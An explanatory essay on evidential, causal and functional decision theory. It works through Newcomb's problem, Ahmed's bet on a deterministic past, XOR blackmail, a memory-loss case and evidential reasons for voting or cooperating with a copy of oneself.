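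*Functional Decision Theory* explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. Unless one has malfunctioned, it would make no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. A good predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, which is like the second calculator. When you imagine taking both boxes, you should therefore also imagine that the predictor expected it and left the opaque box empty.

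A lesion doesn't work out what Susan is going to do. It causes cancer whether or not she would decide to smoke, so when she imagines smoking she should leave her chance of cancer unchanged. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and also smoking, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT seems to allow. (If the tickle defence works, EDT recommends smoking too, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that it then also recommends taking both boxes.)

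It isn't clear that this distinction favours taking one box when the predictor is Neal's statistical one. She might predict from people's bowling scores or churches, neither of which computes anyone's decision. She seems closer to the lesion than to the calculator, so perhaps FDT should recommend taking both boxes. A predictor who simulates you does compute the same function as you, and FDT clearly recommends taking one box. Neal also takes both boxes in the first case and one in the second, but he takes one only because he might be the simulation.

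The main objection to FDT is that a disposition can be good to have even when acting on it is irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines someone who gets a reward whenever he sincerely believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. He is lucky to be gullible, but the arguments are still bad. The post makes this point against Yudkowsky's advice to start with the people who end up with the most money and infer from them what is reasonable. On this view, you should be glad if you are disposed to take one box, but actually taking only one still gives up $1,000 and gains nothing.

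*Functional Decision Theory* accepts that rewards can make a bad theory look good. If a predictor rewarded people for following the rule "choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet", that rule would make them rich. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you will decide, not to how you reach the decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A causalist will answer that "predictably" describes what you were like yesterday, which you can't change today.

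The objection is harder to resist if both boxes are transparent. You can see whether the million is there, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it, and under both EDT and CDT you should take both boxes. Neal says that Yudkowsky and Soares would still take only one. People who do this whatever they see will usually find the million, because the predictor will have foreseen their choice. But she will occasionally make a mistake, and one of them will see an empty box, take it anyway and leave the $1,000 behind. Wells calls this insane and says that everyone agrees.

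## A bet on what the past was like

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem with the past itself. This makes the problem harder to dismiss on the grounds that nobody has ever met such a predictor. The case requires only that you believe you choose freely and that you believe in *determinism*, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Ahmed says that some of his friends believe both.

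Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, P, written on it. You must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Billy then tells you that P says the past was such as to cause you now to take Bet 2.

Nothing you do can change the past. Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so it dominates. If *q* is the probability you give to P, the causal expected utility of Bet 1 is 11*q* − 1 and that of Bet 2 is 11*q* − 10.

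But if you take Bet 2, the past caused you to take it, so P is true and you win a dollar. If you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose a dollar, which you can work out beforehand. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and collect another dollar each time you took Bet 1. Under EDT, Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1, so you should take Bet 2.

Someone who takes Bet 1 can defend her loss as Chloe defended her $1,000, by pointing out that Bet 2 would have cost her $10. But she knew she could win Bet 1 only if a law of nature failed. Ahmed therefore compares Bet 1 to betting a dollar, at 10 to 1, that the laws of nature will fail within the next five minutes. He reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1.

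### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

Your type here is the state of the world in the distant past. The better world is the one in which P is true, since both bets pay more there. You are certain to take Bet 1 if P is false and have no chance of taking it if P is true. Taking Bet 1 would therefore prove that you live in the worse world, so the rule of thumb forbids it.

Susan's craving screened off her smoking from the lesion, but nothing you notice about yourself can screen off your bet from P. Suppose you learn some fact T about your desires or your way of reasoning, and T leaves some chance that you will take either bet. Then P has a probability of 1 given T and Bet 2, and 0 given T and Bet 1. T may make P more or less likely, but it cannot change these two conditional probabilities. Deliberation closed the gap between Susan's two estimates in Huttegger's model, but here the gap stays at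 100 percentage points until you are certain which bet you will take, and by then you have nothing left to decide. So a defender of EDT cannot use the tickle defence to make the two theories agree, and does not want them to agree in this case.

Ahmed also describes a version without determinism. It replaces P with a fact about the past that is 20 per cent likely if you take Bet 1 and 80 per cent likely if you take Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 or loses $1, and Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. Bet 1 still dominates, but its news value is −20 cents and Bet 2's is 20 cents. This version is less damaging to CDT, because someone who takes Bet 1 no longer knows that she will lose. It is much like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, where many people take both boxes.

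### Choosing between worlds

If determinism is true, a world in which you take Bet 1 and a world with the same laws in which you take Bet 2 must have different pasts. For this reason, Ahmed thinks in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that it is misleading to picture a decision as a fork in a road, with one past behind you and several possible futures ahead. The differences between the pasts are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but they matter in this case because you are choosing between a world in which P was always true and one in which it was always false.

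The blog post *Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further and claims that deciding is only learning which possible world one lives in. It compares people to passengers turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. With a perfect predictor, there is no possible world in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million, so there are only two worlds to compare.

One commenter objects that real steering wheels do steer cars. That seems right, since a car turns left because the driver turned the wheel, even if she was always going to turn it. The post's view also makes it difficult to give advice, because nobody can choose which fact to learn. The post calls one of its own results just a calculation, which people who believe in free will may take as a recommendation. Ahmed avoids this problem because on his view you still choose, though the options differ in their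 pasts as well as their futures.

A causalist may worry that the picture also encourages the exam applicant to think she is choosing a world in which she passed. The picture undermines the idea that all her options share the same past, though it doesn't specify how likely she is to have passed in each world. If she accepts the picture, she needs another reason to ignore what her afternoon reveals about whether she passed.

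### Whether your choice makes P true

Billy's wording gives the causalist an easy reply. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz points out that P implies that you will take Bet 2, so you can make P false by taking Bet 1. P is therefore within your control, and CDT recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed has a more precise version that prevents this reply. You raise your hand to take Bet 1 and lower it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws that actually hold, determines that you lower your hand. Suppose you lower it, so that P is true. On Lewis's account, if you had raised it instead, the past would have been the same until just before you did so. Then a "small miracle", perhaps a single neuron firing in breach of the actual laws, would have led you to raise it. The world in 10 million BC would have been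 no different, so P would still have been true. On this account, you therefore have no control over P.

Schwarz thinks the precise version still misleads people. Billy can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he presumably watches your hand to find out who has won. Your winnings then depend on your hand, which you control, so under CDT you should lower it.

The word "actual" also causes a problem. If you bet that everything is as it actually is, you can't lose. But if you had taken the opposite bet, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems you would have won that bet too. CDT would then appear to recommend betting against a truth of logic. Schwarz thinks the sentence "everything is as it actually is" changes its meaning between the two steps, and that Ahmed's P does too.

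To avoid these problems, P would have to list the arrangements of matter in the distant past that lead you to lower your hand, and the payoff would have to depend on them directly. In that case Schwarz is inclined to raise his hand, though he has no strong intuition about it. He regards P as a prediction made long ago, as in Newcomb's problem. Its truth would be good news, but he can't influence it. This position is consistent, but a causalist who follows him in Ahmed's version knows she will lose a dollar.

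*Decision-making under determinism* identifies the underlying difficulty. A causalist wants to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed, because you can't affect either. But under determinism they jointly settle what you do, so one of them has to change when you imagine doing something else.

If the laws would have been different had you acted otherwise, as Lewis thought, CDT has trouble with a companion case. You must affirm or deny a deterministic theory that your evidence supports, and you want to tell the truth. If you affirm the theory and are right, you would also have been right to deny it, because with the same past, your denial would have required a law to fail, which would have made the theory false. So denying the theory is never worse than affirming it, however strong the evidence for it. Schwarz considers this case a more serious challenge than the bet on P.

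The philosopher Cian Dorr thinks that the past would have been different instead. In that case, P would have been false if you had taken Bet 1, and CDT recommends Bet 2. The philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, answers by rewording P as the claim that the laws, whatever they are, lead from yesterday's actual state of the world to your taking Bet 2. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whichever bet you took, so the truth of the new P doesn't depend on your choice, and CDT recommends Bet 1 again.

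### Ignoring results that can't happen

Determinism rules out two of the four results in Billy's table. Nobody can take Bet 1 and win $10, or take Bet 2 and lose $10. If you ignore those results, you are comparing a loss of $1 with a gain of $1, and the gain is better on any theory.

Ahmed replies that CDT can't ignore them, because it gives each state the same weight for both bets. Solomon makes the related point in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that an impossible combination has no sensible utility, yet the reasoning for taking both boxes gives it a positive probability.

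In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) revise CDT to solve this problem. They imagine Simone, who can bet that a certain claim about the past is true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is and loses $10 if it isn't. She is 99 per cent sure that the claim is true, but she knows that if it is, the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. Under CDT, betting is worth about $9,900. But if she bets, the claim must be false, so she will lose $10.

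On their theory, you first set aside any result you are certain would break a law of nature, then rescale the probabilities of the remaining states and calculate as CDT does. Simone refuses her bet and you take Bet 2. In most decisions, a believer in determinism doesn't know which results the laws rule out, so she considers all of them and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Kment shows that this revision doesn't go far enough. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. If you raise your hand, you win a dollar if P is true or the coin landed heads. If you lower it, you win a dollar if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising your hand means P is false, so you have a 40 per cent chance of winning. Lowering it means P is true, which gives you a 60 per cent chance, so you should lower it. But you could win or lose with either act without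 breaking any law of nature, so according to Kment the revised theory agrees with CDT that you should raise it.

James Joyce takes a different approach. He holds that if the past and the laws settle what you do, you don't really have a choice, so you should decide as if they don't. Kment doubts this, because the past might determine what you do by determining that you make a real decision to do it. He also imagines a bet on determinism itself:

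| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | win $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | lose $1,000,000 | win $1 |

Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it, because she would gain a dollar if it were false.

### Which theory to use

Kment thinks you should use EDT or CDT depending on whether you think facts outside your influence determine your choice. He says that when you evaluate an act, you should hold fixed every fact your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and assume that those facts leave the act possible.

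If you believe in determinism, you think they leave only one act possible, the one you will actually do. Assuming that Bet 1 is possible is then the same as assuming that you take it, so you value the bets as EDT does. If you think the facts leave every act open, the assumption tells you nothing new, and you get the same answer as CDT. If you are unsure, you take an average:

value of *a* = P(determined | *a* is possible) × news value of *a* if determined + P(not determined | *a* is possible) × causal expected utility of *a* if not determined

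In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the million is there. If you are certain that facts unaffected by your choice determine what you choose, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If you are certain that they don't, the values are $500,000 and $501,000.

The average favours one box even when EDT has only a small weight, because EDT favours one box by $979,000 while CDT favours both by only $1,000. Suppose you also think you are equally likely to choose either way, whether or not your choice is already settled. Then you should take one box if you think there is more than about one chance in 500 that your choice is determined by facts it doesn't affect.

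Kment considers the objection that his account gives too much weight to a tiny difference in belief. If you believe the past makes one of your choices 99.99 per cent likely but doesn't settle it, you should take both boxes. If you believe the past settles your choice completely, you should take one, and the value of doing so jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. He replies that the relevant probability jumps too, because the chance of the million, on the assumption that taking one box is possible, rises from 50 to 99 per cent. This explains the jump in value, but anyone who found that jump implausible may find the explanation implausible too.

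His account also implies that whether Susan should smoke can depend on her view of physics, which seems odd when she knows that smoking is harmless. If she believes in determinism and has no craving to notice, she should not smoke, the same result as under EDT. If she is certain that the past leaves her choice open, she should smoke.

### A coin that lands tails when you bet

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, describes a similar difficulty about future chance events. You can bet for free on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100 and a correct bet on tails pays $50, so you should bet on heads. But Satan, whom you have good reason to believe, tells you that the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time when you bet. On that evidence, betting on heads is worth about $1 and betting on tails about $49.50.

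Lewis thought that your confidence in an outcome should normally match its known chance, but he made an exception for people with evidence from crystal balls and the like. That exception supports betting on tails. But suppose you are also free not to bet. Satan has told you only how likely tails is *if* you bet, and in Lewis's version of CDT you can't use probabilities that depend on your act. The theory therefore seems to require you to treat heads and tails as equally likely, and so to bet on heads. Lewis knew such cases were difficult and said he had no firm views about them.

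A causalist can avoid this problem by updating on her own inclinations, as Joyce recommends. Betting is free, so she should expect to bet. Tails is the better choice once she thinks she is more than about 34 per cent likely to bet.

In another version, tonight's coin toss determines whether Newcomb's opaque box will contain a million (tails) or nothing (heads). Satan says that the coin lands tails in 99 per cent of cases when people take one box, and heads in 99 per cent of cases when they take both. Updating on her inclinations doesn't help the causalist here, because taking both boxes still dominates. *Decision and foreknowledge* treats facts about the future as being as fixed as facts about the past. On that view, it makes no difference that the toss is in the future, and this is Newcomb's problem again.

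Price proposes to reconcile CDT and EDT by changing what counts as a cause. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on how confident people should be, given their evidence. On this view, if Satan is reliable, the chance of tails when you bet isn't one half. Price treats causation the same way. An outcome depends causally on an act if an expert deciding whether to do the act would treat it as evidence about the outcome. You should then take one box according to both theories, because doing so counts as helping to bring about the million. Price thinks smoking still doesn't cause Susan's lesion, because she would be wrong to treat her own choice as evidence of it.

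Price allows people to keep a more ordinary notion of cause, but says that a rational person should then follow the evidence when causal and evidential reasoning conflict. Either way, the causalist has to give up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed considers whether a similar theory, which Price developed earlier with Peter Menzies, could defend CDT. On that theory, your choice affects whether P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 2. But if determinism is true, the theory also implies that every human action helps to cause the past events that determined it. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all. He suggests that anyone who accepts the theory can instead conclude from his argument that, if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

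## The blackmail letter and paying for good news

The causalist loses a dollar in Ahmed's bet. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) devised a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* in which the evidentialist loses money instead.

*Functional Decision Theory* retells the case with termites. You have heard a rumour that your house has an infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out whether you would pay her $1,000 if she wrote to you. She sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, or you will pay her on reading the letter. The letter explains all this, and it has just arrived. Should you pay?

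The case is usually called *XOR blackmail*, after the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor doesn't threaten to do anything, and she didn't put the termites there.

Termites don't make people refuse to pay, and refusing doesn't attract termites. The two become connected only because the letter depends on both. Suppose that one house in ten has termites, and picture a thousand owners who would pay and a thousand who would refuse:

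| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 100 owners, no letter | 900 owners, who get the letter and pay |
| Would refuse | 100 owners, who get the letter and refuse | 900 owners, no letter |

Every owner who gets a letter pays if the house is sound and refuses if it has termites. You would never refuse in the desirable world, where the house is sound, so the rule of thumb forbids refusing. Paying is also the better choice under EDT, because its news value is −$1,000, compared with −$1,000,000 for refusing.

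### What the payers lose

The owners who would pay have termites exactly as often as those who would refuse. Each group loses an average of $100,000 to termites, and the payers lose another $900 on average to the predictor.

The difference is much larger in the original version. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The predictor, a researcher who has read the system's source code, asks for $100 million. A system that would pay loses $150 million if there is a scandal and $100 million if there isn't, for an average loss of $100.2 million. A system that would refuse loses $150 million if there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

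Under CDT, the homeowner should refuse because paying can't affect the termites. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this reasoning odd. If she refuses and finds termites, she will say that paying would have left her with the termites and $1,000 poorer. But the letter would then have been false, and the predictor is never wrong. Under functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) also defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, she should also refuse, but because if she were someone who paid, a letter would not have come to her infested house.

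This oddity is a problem for Kment's compromise, which follows EDT whenever facts outside your influence settle what you do. Once the letter has arrived, the state of your house and the predictor's infallibility leave only one act possible. His account therefore seems to imply that you should pay, for the same reason that it implies you should take Bet 2 from Billy. But Billy offers his bet to everyone, so people who always take Bet 2 end up richer, whereas the predictor chooses whom to write to, and people who always pay her end up poorer.

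### Noticing that you are inclined to pay

The tickle defence lets Susan smoke because she has already learned from her craving whatever she could learn about the lesion by smoking. With the blackmail letter, as with Billy's bets, nothing you notice about yourself can make your choice uninformative. However inclined you feel to pay, your house is certain to be sound if you pay and certain to have termites if you refuse. Casper (2020) notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the defence fails whenever the correlation is perfect.

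Suppose instead that the predictor makes mistakes, and is right 90 per cent of the time about payers and refusers alike. With one house in ten infested, your chance of having termites once the letter arrives is about 1 per cent if you pay and 50 per cent if you refuse, so under EDT you should still pay. But if she bases her prediction on an inclination that you can also notice, you know what she predicted. If she predicted that you would pay, she sent the letter because your house has no termites, and you can refuse. The tickle defence therefore works against some fallible predictors.

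*Functional Decision Theory* claims that requiring choices to be ratifiable doesn't help, because an evidentialist pays even if she knows that she is going to. Whether that is right depends on how you read the requirement. On the reading that favoured the exam applicant's free afternoon, you assume a decision and hold fixed what it indicates about your house. If you assume that you will pay, the house is sound, and you would do better to keep the $1,000. If you assume that you will refuse, the house has termites, and paying would only add to the loss. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable act on this reading. The paper's claim is right only if you let the presence of termites vary with what you finally do, even after you have decided.

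An evidentialist who is certain that she will refuse is also safe, because paying then has a probability of zero and no news value. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, following Joyce, that a theory can't be correct if it works only after somebody else has found the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it. They add a case in which EDT keeps someone in a bad habit merely because she expects to continue it. You can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes people do the opposite of what they would otherwise have done, and they then need a $1,000 check-up. An evidentialist who almost always takes the $1 will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1 again. If she had expected to take the $100, she would have taken it.

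### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An evidentialist can point out that a payer has good news. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. *Functional Decision Theory* grants that the letter is always good news for people who pay.

A payer's house was sound before she paid. Payers have termites as often as refusers do, but they get the letter only when they have none. The evidentialist's comparison leaves out the hundred payers with termites and the nine hundred refusers with sound houses, because the predictor sent them no letter. An evidentialist who defends paying as good news for someone already holding the letter concedes that it does nothing to protect houses in general.

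She can also say that EDT gives better advice to someone who chooses a *policy*, a plan for what to do if a letter comes, before any letter has arrived. At that point, a policy of paying is equally likely whether the house is sound or infested, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the rule of thumb doesn't apply. The average loss is $100,900 with a policy of paying and $100,000 with a policy of refusing, so EDT recommends never paying. It would even recommend spending up to $900 on a binding promise to refuse.

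This answer concedes more, because it means that EDT will tell her to pay when the letter comes, although it would have told her beforehand to prevent herself from paying. All she learns in between is that the letter has come, which her earlier calculation already allowed for.

Causalists face a similar conflict, since they would gladly have bound themselves to take one box before Newcomb's predictor examined them. Soares and Fallenstein describe another case, which involves real blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will crash the market and cost a trading system at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. The crash would hurt him too, so he releases the virus only if he is sure the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying causes a smaller loss, so a system that follows CDT pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would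 not have released it if the system had been sure to refuse.

Casper judges decision theories by whether someone who wanted to maximise utility would commit to them in advance. EDT fails this test with the letter, and CDT fails it with Newcomb's boxes. Both fail it in a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $1. If it lands heads, he gives you $10, provided he predicts that you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4.50 on average, but once you know that the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, so evidentialists and causalists both keep the dollar.

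Under Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, you avoid these conflicts by following the plan you would have committed to at the start of your life if you could have. You would refuse to pay when you get the letter, and you would hand over the dollar after the coin lands tails. Many people will find the second recommendation hard to accept, and an evidentialist could use it to argue that policies are the wrong thing to evaluate. She could say that she is choosing now, with the letter in her hand, and that among people in her position those who pay do better. That view is consistent, but it means accepting that she will be poorer over a lifetime of such letters and that she could have foreseen this.

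### Lewis's charge

Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow explains this as favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Paying the predictor seems to fit this description exactly, because it is good news about your house but its only effect is to leave you $1,000 poorer.

Gallow distinguishes evidence about how good the world is from evidence about whether the act itself can make it better. Pressing Paul's button would give him the second kind, because it would be evidence that pressing it will kill him. Paying in response to the letter gives the homeowner only the first kind. It is evidence that the house has no termites, but not that the $1,000 will do the homeowner any good. One could therefore let Paul take account of what his choice reveals and still tell the homeowner to refuse.

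According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it told people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't do this. People who take a pill to convince themselves that they have no termites are as likely to have them as anyone else, so taking it is not good news. This shows that EDT doesn't recommend self-deception, but the homeowner who pays isn't deceiving herself, since her house really is sound. Lewis objects that she has paid for good news about something her payment couldn't change.

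Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. People still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and both functional and cohesive decision theory recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to managing the news. Levinstein has defended functional decision theory. In a convincing example, EDT would recommend a plainly bad choice that its main rivals don't recommend.

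Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. An evidentialist who knew the contents would take both boxes, whatever they were, and the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So she pays the dollar, takes one box and very probably finds $1 million. Paying keeps her from making a later choice that she now expects to regret, so it isn't as foolish as it may look.

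Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the termite letter also supports Lewis's charge. They prefer their own case, which needs no extraordinary predictor and has the agent tamper with the evidence directly.

### John and the red light

An organisation has abducted John and tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and let him go if it landed heads. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes either red or green. It is red 90 per cent of the time if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. His captors erase his memory after each round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He has just seen a red light.

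If John doesn't pay, the chance that he has been sentenced to torture is 90 per cent. If he does pay, he presumably also pays whenever he sees red in the first round. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, because this may be the second round and the light may be red only because he rigged it. His chance of torture in that case is about 86.7 per cent. Anyone would pay a dollar or two to reduce a risk of torture by three percentage points, so under EDT he should pay.

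Compare a thousand captives who always pay with a thousand who never do:

| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Captives tortured | 500 | 500 |
| Captives who see red at least once | 590 | 590 |
| Red lights seen in total | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| Red lights seen by captives who will be tortured | 945 | 900 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |

The payers see 90 extra red lights, half of them before torture and half before release. This makes each red light less alarming without saving anyone. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to paying a migraine-prediction company to send you some false warnings, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings in advance. But if you receive a warning, learning that you had bought them is good news, and John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

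One-boxers' taunt against two-boxers doesn't help the evidentialist here, because those who pay suffer just as much torture and have less money. As in the termite letter, John's starting evidence also depends on what he is like. If he could choose a policy before the first round, his chance of torture would be 50 per cent either way, and under EDT he should keep his dollar.

The percentages depend on a disputed point about memory loss. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once. Captives who see red at least once face torture equally often whether or not they pay (495 out of 590, or 84 per cent), so an evidentialist who accepted this view would refuse to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the problem by making one light bright and the other dim, with a second coin deciding the order. John then never has the same experience twice, and the figures of 86.7 and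 90 per cent hold on all the major views. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the second round with a twin who is sure to choose as John does.

They add that John would still rather pay for every red light than follow a mixed plan, such as paying only for bright ones. This seems wrong. If he has just seen a dim light, only an earlier bright one could have led him to rig it. Paying only for bright lights therefore gives him the same 86.7 per cent and costs him nothing now. The objection to EDT still stands, because John is certain that he treats all red lights alike. But the error shows that the whole value of paying comes from that certainty.

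Isaacs and Levinstein say that the case also works if John is less than certain, and that the tickle defence obviously fails against it. These claims are hard to reconcile. If John only tends to make the same choice each time, because the same inclination influences him, then he can infer what he probably did before by noticing the inclination. His current choice may give him no further evidence, and keeping his dollar would then be permissible under EDT. The tickle defence is certain to fail only if the two choices match perfectly, as the letter matches the termites.

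They also accept that John would probably refuse to pay if his choice had to be ratifiable. Once he assumes that he pays, he already has the good news, so paying gains him nothing. They reject the requirement because it sometimes rules out every available act, as in the case of Paul and the button.

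## Voting and cooperating because people like you will do the same

John's choice was a sign of what he himself had done in another round, but a choice can also be a sign of what other people are doing. Someone who supports a political party and is deciding whether to vote may reflect that many thousands of people with similar views and lives are deciding the same thing. If she stays at home, they probably will too. Her type here is something she shares with them, such as how keen the party's supporters are this year. She would be less likely to stay at home if they were keen, so the rule of thumb forbids staying at home.

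A voter's ballot will almost certainly not decide the result. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) discusses problems of this kind, in which many contributions together produce a good outcome but any one of them often makes no difference, as when people refuse to buy factory-farmed meat. Many philosophers think that if only consequences matter, nobody has a reason to contribute. Nearly all of them assume that the relevant effects of an act are those that wouldn't have happened without it. CDT is built on that assumption. EDT isn't, so under EDT a voter who takes her vote as evidence that a hundred thousand others will vote too may have a reason to vote that she wouldn't have under CDT.

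### An invented election

Quattrone and Tversky, whose students held their arms in cold water to get a sign of a healthy heart, suspected that the same mistake helps explain why people vote. They called it the *voter's illusion*. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, from an archive of anonymous notes by political science students, describes their test. Participants imagined supporting Party A in a fictional two-party state, where each party had 4 million supporters and another 4 million voters were independent.

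One group of participants heard that, according to political analysts, the independents would decide the election. Supporters of the two parties would turn out at equal rates, and it wasn't clear how the independents would vote. The other group heard that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

Under either theory, a participant might take her own vote as a sign that turnout will be high among Party A's supporters. High turnout could win Party A the election if the supporters decide the outcome, but it wouldn't help if the independents do, because Party B's supporters would turn out just as heavily. Her ballot adds one vote to Party A's total either way, so a participant who cared only about her ballot's effect would have no obvious reason to be keener to vote under one theory than the other.

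Participants who heard that supporters would decide the election were more willing to vote. They were also more likely to think their decision would affect whether other supporters of Party A voted.

According to Wikisum, this is much less convincing than the cold-water test, because people's answers on a questionnaire may not match what they would do in a real election. Saying that one would vote requires no sacrifice, unlike enduring the pain of the cold water.

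Another difficulty is that someone who hears that supporters will decide the election may feel that her own ballot has become more important, whatever she thinks about other people. The psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger later ran two studies that separated the belief that others will do as one does from the belief that one's own vote could decide the result. A voter who thinks the election might be tied has a causal reason to vote even if she believes nobody resembles her, while thinking that millions of people resemble her gives her an evidential reason even if she is sure that her own ballot won't matter.

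The voter is under an illusion if she thinks that going quietly to the polls will cause strangers in other towns to go too. But she may be right if she thinks only that her voting is evidence of a high turnout, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain. The dispute is then again about whether this evidence gives her a reason to vote.

### How much a single vote reveals

Suppose you have no idea how many people like you will vote, and you regard every turnout from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. You also regard yourself as a typical member of the group. If you learn that *k* out of *n* other members have voted, a standard result in probability puts the expected turnout at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Your own choice is one more observation, so it changes the figure to:

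if you vote: (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3)

if you abstain: (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3)

The gap between the two is 1/(*n* + 3), and it shrinks quickly as you learn about other people. Suppose that six in ten of those you know about have voted, and that the group consists of Party A's 4 million supporters:

| Others whose choice you know | Expected turnout if you vote | Expected turnout if you abstain | Gap in votes |
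|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | about 1,330,000 |
| 10 | 61.5% | 53.8% | about 308,000 |
| 100 | 60.2% | 59.2% | about 39,000 |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 59.9% | about 4,000 |

With a poll of a thousand people, your choice should change your estimate of turnout by only a tenth of a percentage point, but in a group this large that is 4,000 votes, which could still matter. Suppose Party A is equally likely to finish anywhere between 200,000 votes behind and 200,000 votes ahead. An extra 4,000 votes would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, while your own ballot would raise it by one in 400,000. You should therefore vote under EDT if a victory is worth more than 100 times the trouble of voting, but under CDT only if it is worth more than 400,000 times the trouble.

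These figures leave out Party B. Its supporters have the same weather and read many of the same newspapers, so your choice is probably evidence of what they will do too. If it is half as strong as the evidence about your own side's turnout, the net gain falls from 4,000 votes to 2,000. If it is equally strong, the extra votes cancel out and you are left with your own ballot. An evidentialist therefore has to ask what she shares with her own side but not with the other.

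The gap also shrinks if you aren't typical. If you are voting because your sister is a candidate, your vote is no evidence about whether people whose sisters aren't candidates will vote. If you think there is only one chance in ten that your reasons are typical, the 4,000 votes become about 400, assuming that people with unusual reasons are as likely to vote as anyone else. And if you noticed before deciding that you feel a strong duty to vote, that feeling is already evidence that other supporters feel the same. Acting on it may give you no further evidence, as with Susan and her craving.

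Few people vote because they have compared the news values of voting and abstaining. If this comparison persuades you to vote, your vote is mainly evidence of what other people who make such comparisons will do. An evidentialist could reply that nobody has polled those people. If there are 40,000 of them among Party A's supporters and you have no idea how they will decide, you should expect about 13,000 more of them to vote if you vote than if you abstain, a larger difference than in the poll example. But you know that the argument favors voting, so you should already expect most of them to vote, and your own vote tells you little more.

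### An exact copy of yourself

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which the correlation doesn't shrink at all. You are an AI system running on a deterministic program, and you play a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of yourself. The authorities move the copy far away and show both of you exactly the same things. Each of you can cooperate by sending the other a million dollars, or keep a thousand, and each of you wants money only for yourself.

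| | The copy sends | The copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and keeping the thousand dominates. You can't influence the copy, so under CDT you should keep the thousand. Under EDT, you should send the million, because the copy is then certain to send you a million too.

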